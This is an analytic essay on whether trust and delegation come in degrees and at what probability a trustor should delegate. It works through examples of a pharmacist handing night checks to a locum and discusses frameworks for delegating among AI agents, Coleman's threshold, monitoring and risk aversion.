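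Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. They reply with the example of an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is going out in the company of a young man from her brother's school. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's upbringing and character, not for the probability that she will come to harm. If we knew only that Mr Brown wanted a probability, we couldn't explain why he asks about these things but not about the colour of the young man's car.

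They also argue that equal probabilities can call for different remedies. Suppose the pharmacist puts a second locum's ability, intention and persistence at 0.995 each. The records system where he would work often crashes at night, so she puts his opportunity at 0.70. The product is again about 0.69. To improve his chances, she should have the system repaired or print the records before she leaves. Talking to him about staying alert would not help. A telephone call at two in the morning might help the first locum more than a new computer would.

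Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that the same trustor might delegate to one of these men but not the other. They explain this by people's differing habits and personalities. That may well describe how people choose, but it does not show that they choose wisely. If the pharmacist cannot repair anything tonight, and a missed overdose would be equally bad for the patient in either case, it is hard to see why she should prefer one man to the other. Over a longer period she has a better reason to prefer the second locum, who will be well worth having back once the records system works.

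Williamson could answer that all this is just more probability. The pharmacist needs to know the chance of a good night if she repairs the system, and the chance if she telephones at two. That is true, but she can estimate these chances only from beliefs about what the locum knows, what he means to do and what might stop him. "Trust" is a convenient name for such beliefs, and nobody has proposed a better one. So the objection refutes the view that trust is only the final probability, but it is much weaker against the view that trust consists of the beliefs from which the trustor estimates that probability.

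### Trust as the inverse of monitoring

A parent who phones the babysitter every twenty minutes doesn't seem to trust her much, even if he is sure the evening will go well. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, base their account of degrees of trust on this observation. They cite two earlier versions of it: a late remark of Baier's that trust involves "economizing on monitoring", and the philosopher Arnon Keren's argument that reasons to trust people are also reasons not to monitor them. Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, applied a similar idea to computer programs. Her programs calculate another program's success rate at similar tasks and trust it if the rate is above a threshold, which lets them achieve their goals with less effort.

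Loi and colleagues begin with a narrow definition of reliance. One party relies on another only if:

1. they share a goal;
2. the trustor believes that the chance of achieving the goal depends partly on what the trustee is like, and that this chance is above zero;
3. the relation concerns that one goal and lasts for a limited time.

Under this narrow definition, Kant's neighbours didn't rely on him, because he wasn't trying to help them set their clocks. A manager also doesn't rely on an employee when he assigns her a task he is certain she will fail, to humiliate her. Most people would say the neighbours did rely on Kant, but the narrow definition suits delegated work, where both parties usually want the task done.

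The degree of trust then depends on what the trustor expects and how much she plans to monitor. Let p be her probability of success, G what she gains from success and L what she loses from failure. Loi and colleagues define the "stakes" as

S = pG − (1 − p)L

The name is odd, because S is the trustor's expected gain, not the amount at risk. Monitoring, m, is the amount she plans at the outset to spend on checking and correcting the trustee's work. Checking his references before she hires him doesn't count. Since monitoring usually makes success more likely, p rises with m. On their account, only relations with a positive expected gain involve trust, and two principles govern the degree of trust. First, if the trustee seems as reliable as before, more planned monitoring means less trust. Second, if planned monitoring stays the same, a higher expected gain means more trust. They hold G and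 L fixed when they apply the second principle, so the expected gain can rise only because the trustee seems more reliable.

Their example is Claire, the head of a company, who wants her employees to carry out a project. Success would gain her $150,000 and failure would lose her $100,000. With no monitoring she would be 60% confident, which gives an expected gain of $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 worth of her time on monitoring, and this raises her confidence to 86% and her expected gain, before she subtracts the cost of the monitoring, to $115,000. In one version of their formula, her degree of trust is

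1 / (1 + ln(115,000 / 50,000)) ≈ 0.55

where ln is the natural logarithm. If she planned no monitoring, the two amounts would be equal, the logarithm would be 0 and her trust would be 1, or full trust. So Claire is 86% confident that the project will succeed, but trusts her employees only a little more than halfway.

The two figures differ because much of Claire's confidence rests on her own supervision, and counting that as trust in the employees would be misleading. But one could allow for this more simply by asking how confident she would be if nobody checked. Her answer is 60%, which is still an ordinary probability.

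The formula also gives a strange result when there is no monitoring. Suppose Claire is only 45% confident without monitoring, which still gives her a positive expected gain of $12,500. If she decides not to monitor, perhaps because she is about to go into hospital, the formula gives her full trust in her employees, just as it would if she were 99% confident. Loi and colleagues accept that high trust can arise when monitoring isn't feasible, even if the trustor doesn't think the trustee highly trustworthy. But someone who thinks failure is more likely than not would not ordinarily say that she trusts people fully.

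Loi and colleagues describe two other problem cases for their approach. A trustor may leave a trustee unsupervised because he is so bad at taking correction that supervising him is pointless. Or someone may threaten the trustor to stop her from monitoring. They say, surely rightly, that a threat gives her no reason to think the trustee more trustworthy. But then how much she monitors is an unreliable guide to how trustworthy she thinks he is. Monitoring doesn't always indicate doubt, either. When a hospital requires two signatures for every dose of morphine, the second person to sign may have no doubts about the first.

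The figure of 0.55 also depends on an adjustable quantity in the formula, which controls how quickly trust falls as monitoring rises. Another value they consider for this quantity would give Claire 0.43 on the same facts. To choose the value, they suggest asking her how much she trusts her employees when there is very little monitoring, so the measure partly depends on the kind of self-report that questionnaires already collect.

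The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a person who monitors a trustee beyond a certain point can trust at all. The answer probably depends on why she monitors. She can choose to plan monitoring for its benefits, but she can't choose her opinion of the trustee that way. It therefore seems better to treat monitoring as evidence of how much she trusts, and as one of the terms on which she delegates a task, than as part of the trust itself.

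### Intensity, breadth and scope

Loi and colleagues also separate three quantities that people often confuse when they talk about how much someone trusts. *Intensity* is how much a trustor trusts one trustee to achieve one goal. *Breadth* is how many people she trusts, and *scope* is how many different goals she trusts a single person with. Robbins (2016, *Sociology Compass*) similarly distinguishes how one trusts, whom one trusts and what one trusts them to do.

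The pharmacist might trust twenty of the agency's locums to check adult doses, but none of them to prepare chemotherapy. Her trust is broad because it covers many people, but its scope is narrow. If she trusts one old colleague with any job in the pharmacy, her trust has a wide scope but covers only one person. How intensely she trusts someone is a separate matter. She may trust all twenty locums to check doses and still think each only slightly more likely than not to get through the night without a mistake.

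Ordinary phrases about trust are ambiguous. "She's a very trusting person" usually refers to breadth, and "I'd trust him with anything" to scope, though listeners may take either as evidence of intensity. Someone who would leave a friend in charge of anything from a cat to a company may still expect him to make occasional mistakes with each.

### Does trust come in degrees at all?

According to Loi and colleagues, philosophers have mostly written about trust as something a person either has or lacks. They observe that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mentions dozens of works on trust but none that analyses what it is to trust someone to a certain degree. Some philosophers do acknowledge degrees of trust, but without explaining them. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, remarks that we trust our spouses, friends, children and colleagues "to varying degrees", and Hieronymi's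 purist notion of trust also allows for degrees.

Some of the talk of trust as all-or-nothing comes from using "trust" mainly to name an act, as Pettit (2004) does. That usage alone would leave nothing to dispute, but some people think the attitude of trust is also all-or-nothing, at least between friends.

If a woman had told her oldest friend a secret and the friend asked whether she trusted her, the answer "About 94 per cent" would probably hurt, even though few people could honestly claim to be more trustworthy than that. Williamson held that trust in personal relationships differs in kind from the calculation he found at Hambros. According to Cohen, Williamson thought such trust requires people to forgo monitoring and be ready to forgive, and that it puts the relationship on "all-or-none terms".

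The woman's trust may still have a degree, despite her friend's reaction. A figure as exact as 94 suggests that she has been calculating the chance of betrayal, and her friend may mind the calculation more than the result. People also often compare how much they trust different people. The woman may trust this friend with secrets more than she trusts her brother, and if the friend becomes careless, that trust may fade for years before it is gone.

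However, these comparisons only put people in order. If the woman trusts her friend more than her brother, and her brother more than her neighbour, it doesn't follow that the first difference is twice the second, or that either has a definite size. The product formula needs real numbers, since one can't multiply "fairly sure" by "very sure". Trust in a friend may therefore come in degrees that are nothing like percentages. Numbers are more reasonable for the night's checks, because the pharmacist can count how often locums have completed them.

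Cohen allows for partial trust in another way. He thinks trusting someone means relying on her commitment *instead of* on contracts or other means of compelling her. Suppose a company's contract with a supplier has penalties for late delivery, but the company takes the supplier's word about the quality of the goods. It trusts her about quality but not about punctuality. The more safeguards it gives up, the more it trusts her. On this view, trust can be all-or-nothing about each matter and still come in degrees overall, although these degrees are more like differences in scope than in intensity.

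Belief, like trust, can be described as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. A man may believe that his train leaves at nine, and he may also be more confident of this than of the platform. Some philosophers hold that believing something outright just means being confident of it above a certain threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi say much the same about trust. A trustor trusts the trustee with a task, in the all-or-nothing sense, whenever her degree of trust exceeds a threshold. In their example, a degree of 0.6 is merely sufficient if the threshold is 0.55, while 0.95 is strong trust. We can then correctly say both that she trusts the trustee and how much, just as we can call a man tall and also give his height.

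But a high probability doesn't always seem to be enough for trust. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery is almost certain that it will lose, yet many people would hesitate to say that she believes it will, and she doesn't throw it away. Similarly, suppose the agency's records show that 99 in 100 of its locums complete the night's checks. The pharmacist puts the probability that a locum she has never met will complete them at 0.99, but if a nurse asks whether she trusts him, she may well say that she doesn't know him. She puts it at only 0.95 for a colleague of ten years, yet she says at once that she trusts him. Her trust in the colleague seems to rest on what she knows about him in particular. She also regards whether he will do the checks as settled and doesn't go on looking for evidence.

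If this is right, trust has an all-or-nothing form that is not just a high degree of graded trust. This would explain why friends dislike being told how much they are trusted as a percentage, since a person who gives one seems not to have made up their mind. It would also mean that someone can trust two people outright and still trust one more than the other. The pharmacist might regard it as settled that either of two old colleagues would do the checks, but prefer one of them on a night when half the prescriptions are for newborns.

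The graded form of trust is more useful for deciding whether to delegate. Suppose the pharmacist would leave the locum in charge on a quiet Monday night but would stay on Tuesday, when the wards are full of patients for whom a wrong dose could be fatal. She has learned nothing new about him and thinks him no more likely to make a mistake with any given prescription. If trust were all or nothing, she would have to stop trusting him on Tuesday for a reason unrelated to him. Because trust comes in degrees, she can trust him equally on both nights but require more trust to leave him in charge on Tuesday, when the patients are in more danger.

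## Why delegating is all-or-nothing, and whether partial delegation is an exception

The pharmacist's trust in the locum may be 0.69, but when her shift ends, she either leaves the night's checks to him or keeps them. Castelfranchi and Falcone write that only the decision to delegate "is discrete: either trust is sufficient or it is not". They make this point while criticizing the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had kept the word "trust" for gambles in which the trustor could lose more than she could gain. They see no reason for trust to begin suddenly at that threshold, because it is continuous.

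The claim that delegating is all-or-nothing is defensible only for a particular task, on particular terms, at a particular time. Once these are specified, the pharmacist either delegates or she doesn't. How much she delegates, and on what terms, can still vary. She could leave the adult wards to the locum and keep the children's wards, or let him do everything while she sleeps down the corridor. So it makes sense to say that a manager delegates a lot, or ought to delegate more.

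### Deciding and expecting

The pharmacist could spend a whole week thinking the locum has a 0.69 chance of completing the checks, without ever having to revise that to 0 or 1. But she can't leave open whether to delegate the checks, because someone has to do them at the end of the shift.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Richard Holton defines a choice as the act of forming an intention that concludes deliberation about what to do. He points out that people often choose something without judging it best, for instance because they are indifferent between the options. If the pharmacist is indifferent between going home and staying, she can still decide to go home, and she has then decided as completely as if the reasons for going had been overwhelming.

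Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, starts from the fact that people have little time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. On his account, plans help by ruling out conflicting options, so that people needn't keep considering them. Once the pharmacist has decided to go home, she can promise to be back for dinner and stop looking for someone to share the night's work. An expectation of 0.69 wouldn't let her do either, since it is compatible with both going and staying.

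Bratman also argues that people act on what they *accept* as well as on what they believe. To accept a proposition is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. Practical pressures can make this reasonable in one context, even if one doesn't believe the proposition and wouldn't accept it in another context. When the pharmacist plans her evening, she takes it as given that the locum will do the checks, and she doesn't scale her plans to her degree of confidence. But if the hospital's insurer asked her whether the checks were certain to be complete by morning, she would say that something might go wrong. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence as well as from belief. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that the locum will cope needn't act on it, whereas the pharmacist acts on it by leaving the building.

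Acceptance explains how a graded expectation can lead to an ungraded act. The pharmacist uses her estimate of 0.69 to decide whether to plan on the locum doing the checks. Once she has decided, she plans most of her evening without using the number.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* describes the decision more exactly. When a trustor who trusts someone with a task decides to rely on him, she adds two goals, to get the result through him and not to produce it herself. A pharmacist who admired the locum but still meant to check every prescription herself would lack the second goal and would have given him nothing to do.

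### Tentative decisions and backup plans

McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, describes the ordinary view that intending, unlike pain, does not vary in intensity. On this view, someone who intends to do something is simply committed to doing it. But he then raises a puzzle, because intention is closely connected to belief and desire, which both come in degrees. One answer is that graded inputs can have an ungraded result, as when a candidate who wins a committee vote by nine to eight gets the whole job.

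People hold their decisions more or less firmly. The pharmacist may have decided to go home but be ready to stay if a single nurse looks worried, or she may be determined to go whatever anyone says. This difference of degree remains even if the task and the terms are the same, but it is a difference in how much it would take to make her reconsider. Until she does, the locum has the same work to do either way.

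Holton has argued that some intentions are *partial*. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* describes and criticizes Holton's example. In the example, your library books are badly overdue, and you will lose your borrowing rights unless you return or renew them today. You could drop them off on the way home, but after the departmental seminar you are likely to cycle straight past the library. You could renew them online, but you would need your laptop and the password, which is on a scrap of paper somewhere at home. So you pack both the books and the laptop.

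This seems rational. But you know that returning the books rules out renewing them, so it would be irrational to intend both outright. You also don't merely intend to do one or the other, since that wouldn't explain why it would be irrational to leave the laptop behind. Holton concludes that you have two partial intentions. He calls an intention partial if you also have an alternative intention designed to achieve the same end.

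Archer objects that this describes the cases that need explaining but leaves unclear what a partial intention is. He also thinks ordinary intentions are enough to explain these cases, because you can consistently intend to *try* to return the books and to *try* to renew them, even though you can't succeed at both.

The pharmacist would have a backup plan like this if she left the checks to the locum but arranged to come back if he didn't answer the telephone at two. Even if Holton is right about such cases, his definition doesn't make her delegation a matter of degree. An intention either has an alternative alongside it or it doesn't, so the definition doesn't allow for intending something to degree 0.4. The locum still has all the checks to do, even though the pharmacist has a plan in case he fails.

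### Part of the task, and more or less discretion

If the pharmacist leaves the adult wards to the locum and keeps the children's wards herself, she has delegated one task and kept another. We can call this partial delegation as long as we remember that it combines two complete decisions. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a trustor may trust only some of a trustee's capabilities, and so she "delegates more or less" on different aspects of the work. The more parts a task has, the more closely she can match the share she delegates to her trust.

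Discretion is a harder case, because two trustees can have the same wards and very different amounts of freedom. The pharmacist might tell the locum to compare each dose with a printed table and ring the doctor about any dose above the limit. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this *closed* delegation, because she has specified the steps. In *open* delegation, she might tell him to make sure that nobody gets a dangerous dose and let him choose the method. Even expert trustors often need open delegation. The pharmacist, for example, can't write instructions at six in the evening for a prescription that a doctor will improvise at three in the morning.

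How much she trusts the trustee affects which she chooses. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that overconfident people delegate too openly, leaving choices to a trustee who can't make them well. Overcautious people specify too much and waste the trustee's knowledge.

A defender of the thesis can reply that more discretion means more decisions for the trustee to make, and that the pharmacist either hands over each decision or keeps it. Under open delegation, the locum also decides which ward to check first, whom to ring and when to refuse a prescription. Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly say that someone who openly delegates an action also delegates searching for a plan and sometimes choosing between plans.

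But nobody writes down all these decisions. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, since even someone following orders must adjust as he works. They also describe trustees who do more than the trustor asked, or achieve the result she wanted by a different method. Suppose the locum finds that a dose is safe, but persuades the doctor to switch to a better drug. He means to help, but the pharmacist may think he overstepped. If her instructions and the hospital's customs don't cover the point, there may be no answer to whether she had left that decision to him. That would be a gap in what she delegated rather than partial delegation of the decision.

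### Levels of automation

Engineers have their own way of ranking how much a person leaves to a machine. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for sharing work between people and computers. In a later version that researchers often use, the computer:

1. offers no help;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
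5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out;
7. acts, then informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The numbered levels differ in kind rather than in degree. Each step up gives the computer something that the person used to do, or removes a safeguard that she used to have. At level 5 the software cancels a prescription only if the pharmacist approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects. At level 7 it tells her about the cancellation afterwards, while at level 8 it tells her only if she asks.

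The scale also puts different kinds of work in a single order. Later researchers separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A hospital could automate the first two completely and leave the others to the pharmacist, who might not be able to tell from a single level number which stages the software handles. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, similarly list several things that people can adjust separately, including how open the delegation is, whether the trustee may reopen negotiations, and how much and what kind of control the trustor keeps.

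### Supervising and taking the task back

If the pharmacist sleeps in the on-call room, ready to take over, she seems to have delegated less than if she had gone home. Falcone and Castelfranchi would separate the task from the job of verifying that it was done. A trustor can leave the verifying to the trustee, give it to a third party, do it herself or let nobody do it. The pharmacist in the on-call room has delegated the checks but is still responsible for supervising them.

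Her power to take over also doesn't make the delegation partial while it lasts. If I lend you a book and say I may want it back on Friday, you have the whole book until then. Likewise, the locum has all the checks until she takes over, which ends the delegation or limits it to the prescriptions he has already dealt with.

How useful this power is depends on what she can still undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which isn't. A pharmacist who wakes at four can take over the remaining checks but can't undo a dose that a nurse gave at three.

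Steering a car is a more awkward example. Some cars apply a gentle force to the steering wheel to keep the car in its lane while the driver is also steering, and engineers can make that force as strong or as weak as they like. We can't divide the steering into the machine's part and the driver's part, as we could with the wards, though we could still say that the driver has delegated a correction of limited strength and kept the rest.

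### Passing work between AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for passing work among people and AI agents, programs that can plan and act for someone. They treat delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates tasks and also transfers authority and responsibility. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to arrange a trip to a conference. It asks a second agent to book the flights, and that agent asks a third to handle the payment. We then need to know who does what, what each agent may do, and who is responsible for mistakes.

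Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent keep dividing a job until someone can verify the result of each piece. They distinguish *atomic execution*, in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from *open-ended delegation*, in which it may set and pursue its own goals along the way. An agent's task can even be to find other agents and assign work to them. If an agent does part of a job badly, another agent can take over that part midway.

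Authority needs separate rules. An agent should pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs for its piece of the work. For example, the second agent might let the third pay for one flight without giving it access to your bank statements. Agents that have earned little trust get spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with good reputations work with little interference. Delegating authority is still all-or-nothing, because an agent either has each permission or lacks it. This is also true of the finer permissions that Tomašev and colleagues want when they say that permissions must go beyond "binary access". Their examples are permission to read certain rows of a database without changing them, and permission to run a particular function and nothing else.

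Responsibility doesn't move down the chain in the same way. If the third agent pays for the wrong flight, your assistant holds the second agent liable. The second agent can seek compensation from the third, but can't excuse itself by blaming it. For long chains, where nobody could expect you to inspect every agent, Tomašev and colleagues suggest contractual stopping points they call "liability firebreaks". An agent at a firebreak must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask you for new authority.

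So the second agent may have handed over the whole payment task and a small part of its own authority, but kept all of its responsibility to your assistant. These are three separate answers to how far it delegated the payment, and combining them into a single level of delegation would hide what a person needs to know when the wrong flight appears on the bill.

Tomašev and colleagues are less careful about trust. They define it as the trustor's degree of belief that the trustee can do the task as she wants, but on the same page they call it a private threshold that she sets. Gambetta's definition similarly mixes the degree of belief with the threshold.

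In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu describes "background delegation", in which software keeps handling bookings, payments or recurring paperwork while its user attends to other things. This makes it harder to find the moment when the user decided to delegate. He worries that the software's authority may come from default settings or from broad consent that the user gave without much thought. A user who doesn't know that the software renews her insurance every year depends on it but hasn't delegated the renewal, because she never left it to the software. If she knows and lets it continue, she has delegated it. Mateescu wants users to authorize such tasks explicitly, set limits on them and be able to revoke that authorization. This would protect users and make it clearer what they have delegated.

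### Money, and whether the thesis is trivial

An investor can leave £1,000, £1,001 or any other sum up to her whole savings with a fund manager. (Economists use a similar choice to study trust in experiments.) If she trusts the manager a little more next year, she can send a little more. This can make delegation seem to come in degrees.

One could reply, as before, that the amount is part of what she delegates and that she either sends or keeps each pound. But this makes the thesis look trivial. Bathwater has either reached a given temperature or not, and nobody concludes that warmth is all-or-nothing. If we may divide any quantity into yes-or-no questions in this way, then calling delegation all-or-nothing does not distinguish it from warmth or any other quantity.

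This objection is right that the number of pounds an investor entrusts can vary continuously, for practical purposes. So can the force that a car applies to its steering wheel. A long enough list of yes-or-no answers can describe such a quantity. The thesis therefore allows for people to delegate a little more or a little less.

However, the investor who sends 40 per cent of her savings has fully decided to send that sum. The percentage describes how much she sends, not how decided she is. Trust itself varies in strength, even when the task stays the same. Suppose there are a hundred prescriptions tonight. Putting the locum's chance of checking them all at 0.7 is different from being sure that he will check seventy. The pharmacist can raise her estimate to 0.8 without changing the task, but to delegate more she has to change what she hands over or the terms on which she does so.

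How much this matters in practice depends on how finely people can divide the work. The investor can match small changes in trust with small changes in the sum. A pharmacist with twelve wards can do something similar by changing how many wards she hands over. But if she can only go home or stay, a tiny change in her opinion of the locum, or in how ill the patients are, can change who does the whole night's work.

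Designers of automated delegation have to deal with these sudden changes. Tomašev and colleagues want a delegating agent to keep revising its estimates of how well other agents will perform, and to reassign a task if another agent now looks better. They warn that two barely qualified agents could pass a task back and forth. Their remedies include a waiting period before agents can bid for the task again and higher fees for frequent reassignment. These precautions make sense because a small change in an estimate can move an entire task. If the agent could shift a thousandth of the work each time, the changes would be too small to do much harm.

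Even money is rarely as divisible as it looks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that delegation has overheads, such as negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result, and that these outweigh the value of small enough tasks. The investor has to read the fund's terms and open an account whether she sends £10 or £10,000, so she may send nothing while her trust in the manager grows, and then start with several thousand pounds.

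## How much trust is enough to delegate

If the pharmacist can only go home or stay, there must be some degree of trust, called the delegation threshold, at which going home becomes the better choice. To find it, she has to compare how much she would gain if the locum succeeded, how much she would lose if he failed, and what she could do instead of relying on him.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be her probability that the locum will complete the night's checks. His success is worth G to her, and his failure is worth −L. Her outside option, the best thing she can do without him, is worth A. The zero of this scale is arbitrary, so let it be a night when she stays and does the checks herself, which keeps the patients safe but leaves her worn out the next day.

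If she leaves the checks to the locum, she gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Delegating is better when its expected value is greater than A:

pG − (1 − p)L > A

p(G + L) > L + A

p > (L + A) / (G + L)

Suppose that G is 100, because the patients would be just as safe and she would be fit for work tomorrow. L is 300, because if the locum fails, some prescriptions will go unchecked, and one of them might be harmful. If her alternative is to stay, A is 0 and the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. Her beliefs about the locum's opportunity, ability and willingness gave a degree of trust of 0.69, so she should stay. Going home would have an expected value of 69 − 93, or −24.

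She isn't far short of the threshold. If she were certain that the records system would not crash, her trust would rise to 0.77, which is enough for her to go home, whereas certainty about the locum's ability would raise it only to 0.73, which is still too low. Because she is so close, it also matters whether his possible failures are independent. If they would all fall on the same nights, her trust could be as high as 0.90, and she should go home. If the threshold were 0.95, independence wouldn't matter, because she would stay either way.

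### Coleman's bet

James Coleman's condition for placing trust, best known from his book of 1990, is the same formula with A set to 0. He had already given it in a German yearbook for 1981/82. There, Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compares a person deciding whether to place trust with a person deciding whether to place a bet. Each should go ahead if

p / (1 − p) > L / G

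which means that the odds of winning must be better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. The pharmacist could lose three times what she could gain, so she needs odds better than 3 to 1. A probability of 0.69 gives her odds of about 2.2 to 1.

Coleman stresses that placing trust is an action in which the trustor puts resources at someone else's disposal. His condition therefore applies to delegation and similar acts, and whether a person meets it can change while her opinion of the trustee stays the same.

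He also points out that people know the three quantities to different extents. When the manager at Hambros lent the Norwegian shipowner £200,000 over the telephone, he knew exactly what the bank could lose but had only a vague idea of what it could gain, which was mostly the shipowner's future business. If he valued that business at £50,000, he needed a probability of repayment above 0.80, but at £10,000 he needed one above 0.95. So a trustor can be unsure of the threshold as well as of the trustee.

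In another of Coleman's examples, a farmer's baler broke when rain was on the way. A second farmer, who had never met him, baled the whole field and asked only for the cost of the fuel, counting on similar help if he ever needed it. The second farmer risked an afternoon's work and some damage to his machine, but he limited the risk of damage by driving the baler himself. A trustor can sometimes lower the threshold like this, by reducing what he would lose if his trust were misplaced.

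James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that models like Coleman's leave out the alternatives to trusting. In the models, the game ends if the trustor declines to trust, whereas in life she might take out insurance, supervise the work or go to court. This is a fair criticism of how people use these models, but the mathematics can include alternatives, because Coleman measures gains and losses relative to where the trustor would have been without placing trust. If the pharmacist's outside option is worth 20, then compared with taking it, the locum's success would gain her 80 and his failure would lose her 320. She therefore needs odds of success of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. The formula with A in it gives the same answer, (300 + 20)/400, and its only advantage is that it makes the outside option harder to forget.

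### The outside option

An outside option worth 20 could be another locum, a woman who is also free tonight and whom the pharmacist trusts to degree 0.80. Leaving the checks to her has an expected value of 80 − 60, or 20. The threshold for the man is then 0.80, because the pharmacist should choose him only if she trusts him more than she trusts the woman.

In computer simulations by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, trustors always delegate to whomever they trust most. This rule is right as long as every candidate would bring the same gain and the same loss, but it can fail when these differ. Suppose the pharmacist trusts a third locum to degree 0.85, but he never admits to being behind, so nobody would discover his failure until morning. If that raises the loss to 900, leaving the checks to him has an expected value of −50. The pharmacist should prefer the woman,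 even though she thinks the woman is more likely to fail.

Now suppose that the pharmacist falls ill and no other locum is free, so nobody will check the prescriptions unless this locum does. Her outside option is then worth −200, which is slightly better than the locum's failing because nurses who know that nobody has checked a dose will take more care with it. The threshold is now (300 − 200)/400, or 0.25, so a trust of 0.69 is far more than she needs. Delegating still has an expected value of −24, but that is much better than −200.

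So the same degree of trust in the same man can be too little at five o'clock and enough at six, and no fixed number marks the threshold. James complains that threshold models give only the obvious explanation, that people trust those they think trustworthy enough. He finds it more interesting to ask whether someone might trust a fairly untrustworthy person or refuse to trust a trustworthy one. If "trust" here means delegate, the formula allows both. The sick pharmacist should leave the checks to a locum she trusts to degree 0.30, but on the night when the woman is free, the pharmacist should pass over a man she trusts to degree 0.79.

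Extreme values of A make trust irrelevant. If the outside option is better than the trustee's success, the threshold is above 1, and no degree of trust is enough. If the outside option is as bad as the trustee's failure, the threshold is 0, and any chance of success is enough.

### Delegating with monitoring

The pharmacist might also go home but keep an eye on the work. Suppose she can read the records from her laptop, and she plans to get up at two and look over the prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs. The broken sleep costs her 10, whatever happens. If the locum is failing, she will catch the worst errors, which cuts the loss to 60. With A at 0 again, she should delegate on these terms if

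100p − 60(1 − p) − 10 > 0

which gives a threshold of 70/160, or about 0.44. With trust of 0.69, the expected value is about 40, so she should go home and set her alarm.

This calculation assumes the locum works equally well whether or not she checks. In James's model, an employee who knows his employer may catch him shirking is more likely to do the work. If the same is true of the locum, monitoring raises p as well as reducing the loss, which strengthens the case for it.

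Getting up at two to monitor the locum saves the pharmacist 240 if the locum fails and costs her 10 either way, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of failure is above 10/240, or about 0.04. She should therefore stay if her trust is below 0.44, delegate and monitor if it is between 0.44 and 0.96, and go home and sleep until morning only if it is above 0.96.

Some writers use the word "trust" only for this last policy. James says that an employer trusts a worker if she assigns him a task and lets him do it without supervision. Powers (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, similarly models trust as a strategy of no longer verifying what a partner does once the partner has been cooperative enough. Marsh, in *Can We See It?*, concludes from President Reagan's phrase "trust, but verify" that anyone who has to verify does not have the trust needed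 for the job. But on the pharmacist's figures, she ought to verify a locum's work even though she trusts him to degree 0.95, because checking takes little effort.

### Whether to find out more

Before deciding, the pharmacist could call the last hospital where the locum worked. Coleman says that trustors look for information to move their estimate as far as possible from the critical point, in either direction, so they can be surer of deciding correctly.

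How much the call is worth depends on whether it could change her decision. Suppose she expects a good reference or a poor one with equal probability, and a good one would raise her trust from 0.69 to 0.80, while a poor one would lower it to 0.58. If she can't monitor and her alternative is to stay, the threshold is 0.75. Without the call she will stay, which is worth 0. If she calls, she has an even chance of a good reference, which would make going home worth 20, so the call is worth 10 to her. She should make it if she values the time and trouble it takes at less than that. If she is ill and the threshold is 0.25, she will leave the checks to the locum whatever the hospital tells her, so the call might make her feel better but wouldn't help her decide.

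Castelfranchi and Falcone think that a trustor should stop collecting evidence when more of it would be worth less than what it takes to get it. They say that a trustor who continues past that point needs too much security. They distinguish this from overconfidence, in which a trustor overrates the trustee or accepts too much risk.

### Attitudes to risk and unacceptable damage

Coleman's condition is meant for a trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Many people dislike it, especially when they could lose a lot. Suppose an investor has £3,000. If she leaves it with a fund manager, she will have £4,000 if he succeeds and nothing if he fails. She stands to gain £1,000 or lose £3,000, so Coleman's threshold is 0.75, as it was for the pharmacist. But the fourth thousand pounds would probably matter less to her than the first, which pays the rent.

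Chris Snijders and Gideon Keren allow for this by using utilities, which measure how much an outcome matters to the person, in place of sums of money. As James reports their model, the trustor should trust if

p > (U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z))

where x is what she ends up with if the trustee honours her trust, y what she has if she doesn't trust him, and z what she has left if he abuses it. This is the delegation threshold again, with utilities for x, y and z in place of G, A and −L. One common way to represent a cautious person is to let utility be the square root of wealth. The investor's threshold is then the square root of 3,000/4,000, or about 0.87. She may think as well of the manager as a bolder investor does and still keep her money in the bank. Snijders and Keren also consider the regret that a trustor feels when she has misplaced her trust. Regret makes failure worse for her than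 the loss of the money alone, so it raises the threshold further.

Castelfranchi and Falcone think even this leaves out the limit a trustor can have on *acceptable damage*. In their model, if failure could do more harm than the limit allows, she does not delegate, however unlikely the failure and however large the gain. No value of L in the formula has this effect. When L is 9,900 and A is 0, the threshold is 0.99, so a pharmacist who trusted the locum to degree 0.999 should go home, but if her limit were 5,000, she should stay because the possible loss exceeds it.

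Such a limit is sensible for losses a person can't recover from. An investor who makes many bets at good odds can expect to come out ahead over the years, unless one of them can take everything she has. A limit also protects people from errors in their own estimates. Someone who estimates the chance of disaster at one in a thousand may have no idea whether it is that or one in fifty.

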